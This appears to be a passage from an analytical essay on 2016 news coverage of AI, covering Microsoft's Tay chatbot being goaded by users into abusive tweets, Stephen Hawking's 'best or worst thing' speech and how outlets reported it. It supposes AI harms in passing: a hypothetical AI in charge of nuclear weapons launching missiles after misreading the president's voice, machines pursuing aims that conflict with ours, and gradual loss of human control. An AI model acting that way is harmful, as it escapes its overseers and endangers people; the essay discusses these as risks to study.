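Stories that presented Tay as the victim were nearly three times as common as stories that presented the people it had insulted as victims. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the media adopted Microsoft's account. They think everyone involved shares responsibility for Tay's behaviour, but only Microsoft is accountable for it. The company's influence on the news is consistent with other researchers' finding that British coverage of AI in 2018 depended on industry sources.

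The figures do not show how The Guardian compared with the other outlets, because the study gives only totals. A story could also name users as the culprits and still criticise the company, as Hunt did when she called it somewhat surprising that Microsoft had not allowed for Twitter users' habits. The study's stated sample period is April to November 2016, but Hunt, Hern, Mason and Gibbs all published in March. Either the stated period is wrong or the sample leaves out The Guardian's main articles on Tay. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues also describe Tay's behaviour after its return as even worse than before, which doesn't match what Meyer saw.

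### Shared agency

Neff and Nagy studied public reactions to Tay rather than news coverage. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April, and read them for recurring themes. Some users saw Tay as a victim, a naive program that people had corrupted. Others saw it as a threat and compared it with the machines in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy do not report how many tweets expressed each view, so their study does not show which was more common.

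They found both views unsatisfying because one puts all the power to act in the users and the other puts it in the machine. Their alternative, "symbiotic agency", builds on the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, in which a person gets something done through somebody else. Twitter users acted through Tay, which voiced their words to a large audience, and Tay needed their messages in order to respond. What Tay could do also depended on what people imagined it was for. Microsoft had intended Tay to entertain people, but many users treated it as a test of what they could make a machine say.

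This describes well how the tweets came about and explains why similar technology could behave so differently in China and the United States. It is less useful for assigning blame, because two parties can jointly cause a result without having equal power to prevent it. Only Microsoft could remove the repeat command, add filters or switch Tay off.

### Tay and larger dangers

The Guardian's apology story and Gibbs's report treat Tay as an embarrassing failure on Twitter. Neither mentions lost jobs, weapons, superintelligence or any AI risk other than abusive output. Mason's headline warns about hateful people rather than powerful machines. Tay's makers had failed to foresee its behaviour, and Millar took that kind of surprise as a loss of control in AlphaGo's case. But Tay's makers were still able to shut it down within a day.

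Scherer did connect Tay to larger dangers, in an article for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2015 open letters. He thought blame mattered little for a chatbot but would matter far more for an educational tool or an autonomous weapon that picked up bad behaviour from the people around it. Investigators might be unable to trace what such a system had learned to any one person, because thousands of people might each have contributed a little, some without knowing that the system was observing them. Scherer therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption, though he warned that courts would find it hard to assign liability when many people in different places had built the parts.

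## Hawking's speech: the best or the worst thing for humanity

On 19 October 2016, seven months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Stephen Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The University of Cambridge (2015) had announced in December 2015 that the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, had given £10 million for it. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) describes a ten-year centre led by Cambridge with three partners. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the centre's work at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

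The new centre grew out of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which also studies climate change, disease and war. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, developed the proposal with help from the university's humanities research centre. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) stressed that the new centre would be separate from CSER. Its staff were to study AI's benefits as well as its risks, and planned seven projects for the first three years. The topics included the regulation of autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, and trust and transparency, none of which depends on a superintelligence.

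### The argument of the speech

The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* prints the whole speech, which is only about 400 words long. Hawking argued in five steps:

1. There is no deep difference between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can achieve.
2. Computers can therefore, in theory, emulate human intelligence and exceed it.
3. AI research is moving fast, with enormous investment behind it, and the coming decades will bring far more.
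4. The benefits could include an end to disease and poverty and some repair of the natural world. The dangers include autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, economic disruption, and an AI whose will conflicts with ours.
5. Powerful AI will therefore be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and we do not yet know which.

The second step needs another premise, because a computer that can do whatever a brain can do can't necessarily do more. Hawking had supplied that premise two years earlier in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, an article he wrote with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They pointed out that no physical law stops particles from forming arrangements that compute better than a human brain does. With that premise, the step works for anyone who thinks intelligence is a matter of computation. The words "in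 theory" still leave open whether computers will take ten years or a thousand to surpass the brain.

Hawking cited self-driving cars and the victory at Go as evidence of rapid progress. International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Over* reports that investment in AI rose from $282 million in 2011 to $2.39 billion in 2015. Margaret Boden, who had worked on AI for more than fifty years and also spoke at the launch, was less convinced that the field was advancing quickly. Its progress over the following decade supports Hawking's view.

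Hawking reused much of the 2014 article in the speech but stated some of its claims more strongly. The article, which he co-wrote, had called AI "potentially the best or worst thing" to happen to humanity. In the university's announcement of December 2015 he said it was "likely to be" one or the other, and in October 2016 he said it "will be". The article said AI's achievements would "probably pale" beside later ones, and the speech said they would "surely pale". He was more cautious about success in creating AI, which the article said "would be" the biggest event in human history and the speech said "could be" the biggest in the history of our civilisation. But the widely quoted "best or worst" sentence was the least guarded version of a claim he had been making for two years. Journalists had it the day before he spoke, because the University of Cambridge (2016) included it in a notice on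 18 October.

### Are there only two outcomes?

The fifth step does not follow from the first four, because great benefits and great harms can arrive together. A government could use AI to cure most diseases and also to find and imprison its critics. Three of Hawking's four dangers (weapons, oppression and economic disruption) could exist alongside all the benefits he listed. AI might also matter about as much as electricity, which was neither the best nor the worst thing to happen to humanity.

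Experts surveyed on this question gave considerable weight to outcomes between the best and the worst. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to 549 people, of whom 170 replied. The recipients were participants in conferences on the theory of AI and on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The table gives the average answers.

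| Long-run outcome | All respondents | Most cited authors |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% |
| On balance good | 28% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 18% | 8% |

Respondents as a whole gave the three middle outcomes 58% of the probability, and the most cited authors gave them 72%. Fewer than a third of the people approached replied, and many of those who did had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to run. The question also concerned machines at about human level, which one might expect to have milder effects than a superintelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a much larger survey from 2023, found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%.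 Expert opinion therefore fits Hawking's statement that "we do not yet know which" much better than his claim that AI will be either the best or the worst thing for humanity.

In Hawking's defence, he may have been talking about the very long run. The 2014 article makes a distinction he left out of the speech, between the short-term effect of AI, which depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect, which depends on whether anyone can control it at all. The earlier benefits might no longer matter if machines far more capable than people came to pursue aims that conflict with ours, while people who stayed in control would have help with almost every other problem. Bostrom has defended a general version of this idea. He thinks the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and suggests that many sufficiently good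 civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, call this view Dichotomy and reject it. They imagine a dictator with permanent control of the whole world, whose society could be anything from dreadful to excellent depending on what the dictator wanted. This is Hawking's oppression of the many by the few, made permanent, and it has no natural place in a choice between best and worst. To show why the middle matters, they split the effect of any action x into two parts:

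change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids one, and the subscript b marks what happens without the action. The formula assigns a catastrophe a value of zero. In one example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from engineered diseases from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% worse at all later times. If K_b is 100, the formula's first term is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, a net loss of 4. Anyone who considered only the probability of avoiding catastrophe would see the gain of 1 and approve the plan.

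A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", offers a better reply. The commenter's weaker claim is that middling futures are possible, but most lasting changes that divert civilisation from its best course leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. That may well be right, and it would explain why so much depends on a few early decisions. But Hawking's sentence would still work only as a statement of how much is at stake, not as a forecast. A future with a tenth of the best possible value might be far happier than any period in history, and nobody living in it would call AI the worst thing that ever happened.

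### What the reporters kept

Alex Hern reported on the speech for The Guardian. The archived copy of his article quotes Hawking on the benefits of AI and includes the line about the best or the worst thing. It omits his warning that AI could be the last event in the history of our civilisation, along with the passages on autonomous weapons, oppression by the few and economic disruption. It mentions a machine with a "will of its own" as a past worry of Hawking's, although he raised it again that evening.

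These omissions are only probable, because archives sometimes lose part of an article. *Stephen Hawking*, Chacksfield's short piece for the technology site TechRadar, credits The Guardian and quotes the same benefits but none of the specific dangers. A writer working only from Hern's text would have made much the same selection, although short rewrites leave a lot out anyway.

Other outlets chose very different headlines. The Independent's news report on the speech, *Stephen Hawking*, had a headline warning that AI "could be the greatest disaster in human history". The headline of the BBC's *Stephen Hawking* was about whether AI would "kill or save humankind", and TechRadar's referred to the best of times and the worst of times. VICE News' *Even Stephen Hawking is unsure about what AI means for us* focused on his uncertainty, while Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research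 centre* led with his praise for the centre. The table shows which of Hawking's warnings from the speech appeared in six of the reports.

| Report | Possible last event | Autonomous weapons | Oppression by the few | Economic disruption | AI with its own will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hern, The Guardian (archived copy) | No | No | No | No | As a past concern |
| Chacksfield | No | No | No | No | No |
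| VICE News | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| BBC | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| International Business Times | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Independent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Independent had the most alarming headline but also the fullest report, covering every danger and the benefits too. It even made one benefit sound more certain than Hawking had, by leaving out the "perhaps" when it quoted him saying that AI would help to undo some of the damage from industrialisation. TechRadar, International Business Times and the NZ Herald all printed "We do not know which" without his "yet", the word that expressed his reason for opening a research centre.

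Hawking had not changed his mind since the 2014 article, which already set the end of disease and poverty beside the possible end of humanity. International Business Times nevertheless called the speech far more optimistic than his earlier comments, and Hern's treatment of the machine's will gives a similar impression. Hern's omissions are also unfortunate, because the three missing dangers of weapons, oppression and economic disruption could arise without superintelligence. Readers got an old fear about runaway machines and a hope of curing disease, with very little on the middle ground, which had been the subject of the Guardian's own editorial "passing Go".

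Hern also shortened the name of the older Cambridge centre. The BBC made a similar minor slip when it called the new centre the "Centre for the Study of Intelligence".

### The terminator, and who gains from fear

Hern reported that Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who was the new centre's academic director, had complained about the "terminator" meme, which pictures AI as the killer robot from the films. Price had good reason to complain. In *The Hawking Recursion*, a blog post from the same month, Chace recalls that newspapers had been full of pictures of the Terminator for about a year. But the centre had also invited Hawking, the best-known person warning of human extinction, to open it, and the university had sent out his starkest sentence in advance. The phrase "a will of its own" also anthropomorphises AI and brings the film robot to mind.

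Boden worried instead about people trusting machines that are less able than they seem. AI "has limitations, which present grave dangers given uncritical use", she said at the launch. She told the BBC that she was not worried about imminent extinction, but that she was scared by the enthusiasm in Japan for using robots to care for old and sick people, which she thought might be dehumanising.

An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, went further and argued that talk of doom benefits technology companies and researchers. It said that the choice between extinction and salvation flatters the companies, because it casts their leaders as the people who will decide humanity's fate, and that researchers who speak of an "existential threat" attract generous funding. According to the article, the real dangers are economic and social, above all lost jobs.

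A profit motive is a fair reason to examine such claims closely, but people can also profit from saying true things. The criticism also overlooks that Hawking himself named economic disruption and oppression in his Cambridge speech, and that the centre's first projects were mostly about near-term problems. The same article even includes a convincing story of extinction. An AI in charge of the American nuclear arsenal mistakes a reactor accident for a Soviet attack, takes the president's shaking voice as a sign of coercion, and launches the missiles. The article presents this as incompetence rather than malice, which is a useful correction to the image of the killer robot. But the scenario is still an existential risk from AI, and it requires neither superintelligence nor a machine with a will of its own.

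### Intelligence that nobody notices

The Guardian argued in another 2016 editorial, "look out, it's ahead of you", that superhuman intelligence might emerge unnoticed from people and computers combined. In his speech, Hawking had counted "our own minds" being "amplified by AI" among the benefits. He also described the creation of AI as an event, which suggests that people will know when it happens. If the editorial is right, there might be no such moment, and so no obvious time to stop and take precautions.

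The idea has some support in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers any sufficiently capable intellect, not only a single machine. The employees of a large company already know and do things together that none of them could manage alone. But if every capable organisation counts, superhuman intelligence is centuries old and computers have only added to it, which weakens the argument. The editorial's claim becomes interesting if computers take over so much of the thinking that the people involved can no longer follow or correct it. The risk would then be a gradual loss of control, even though people still worked in the organisation.

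The Guardian's website also carried the more familiar picture of superintelligence that year, in The Observer's June interview with Bostrom. He was a subject of the coverage, a source for Hawking's ideas and the head of the new centre's Oxford branch. Chace thought Hawking's earlier comments owed a lot to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

### Hawking's December column

In December Hawking wrote his own column for The Guardian, which was not mainly about extinction by machines. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2016) quotes his prediction that AI would extend the destruction of jobs "deep into the middle classes", leaving only the most caring, creative or supervisory roles. The caring roles may be less secure than he supposed if Boden was right about the temptation to give them to robots.

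Hawking expected the lost jobs to widen inequality further. GeekWire quotes him as explaining that the internet and its platforms let very small groups make enormous profits while employing very few people. He listed this alongside climate change, pandemics and mass migration, and concluded that humanity had reached "the most dangerous moment" in its development.

The Guardian did publish Hawking on economic disruption, about six weeks after Hern had apparently left it out, though in a column and not a news report. The column also contains the best answer to Hawking's speech, because it describes a mixed outcome. He wrote of the new economy, "This is inevitable, it is progress, but it is also socially destructive".
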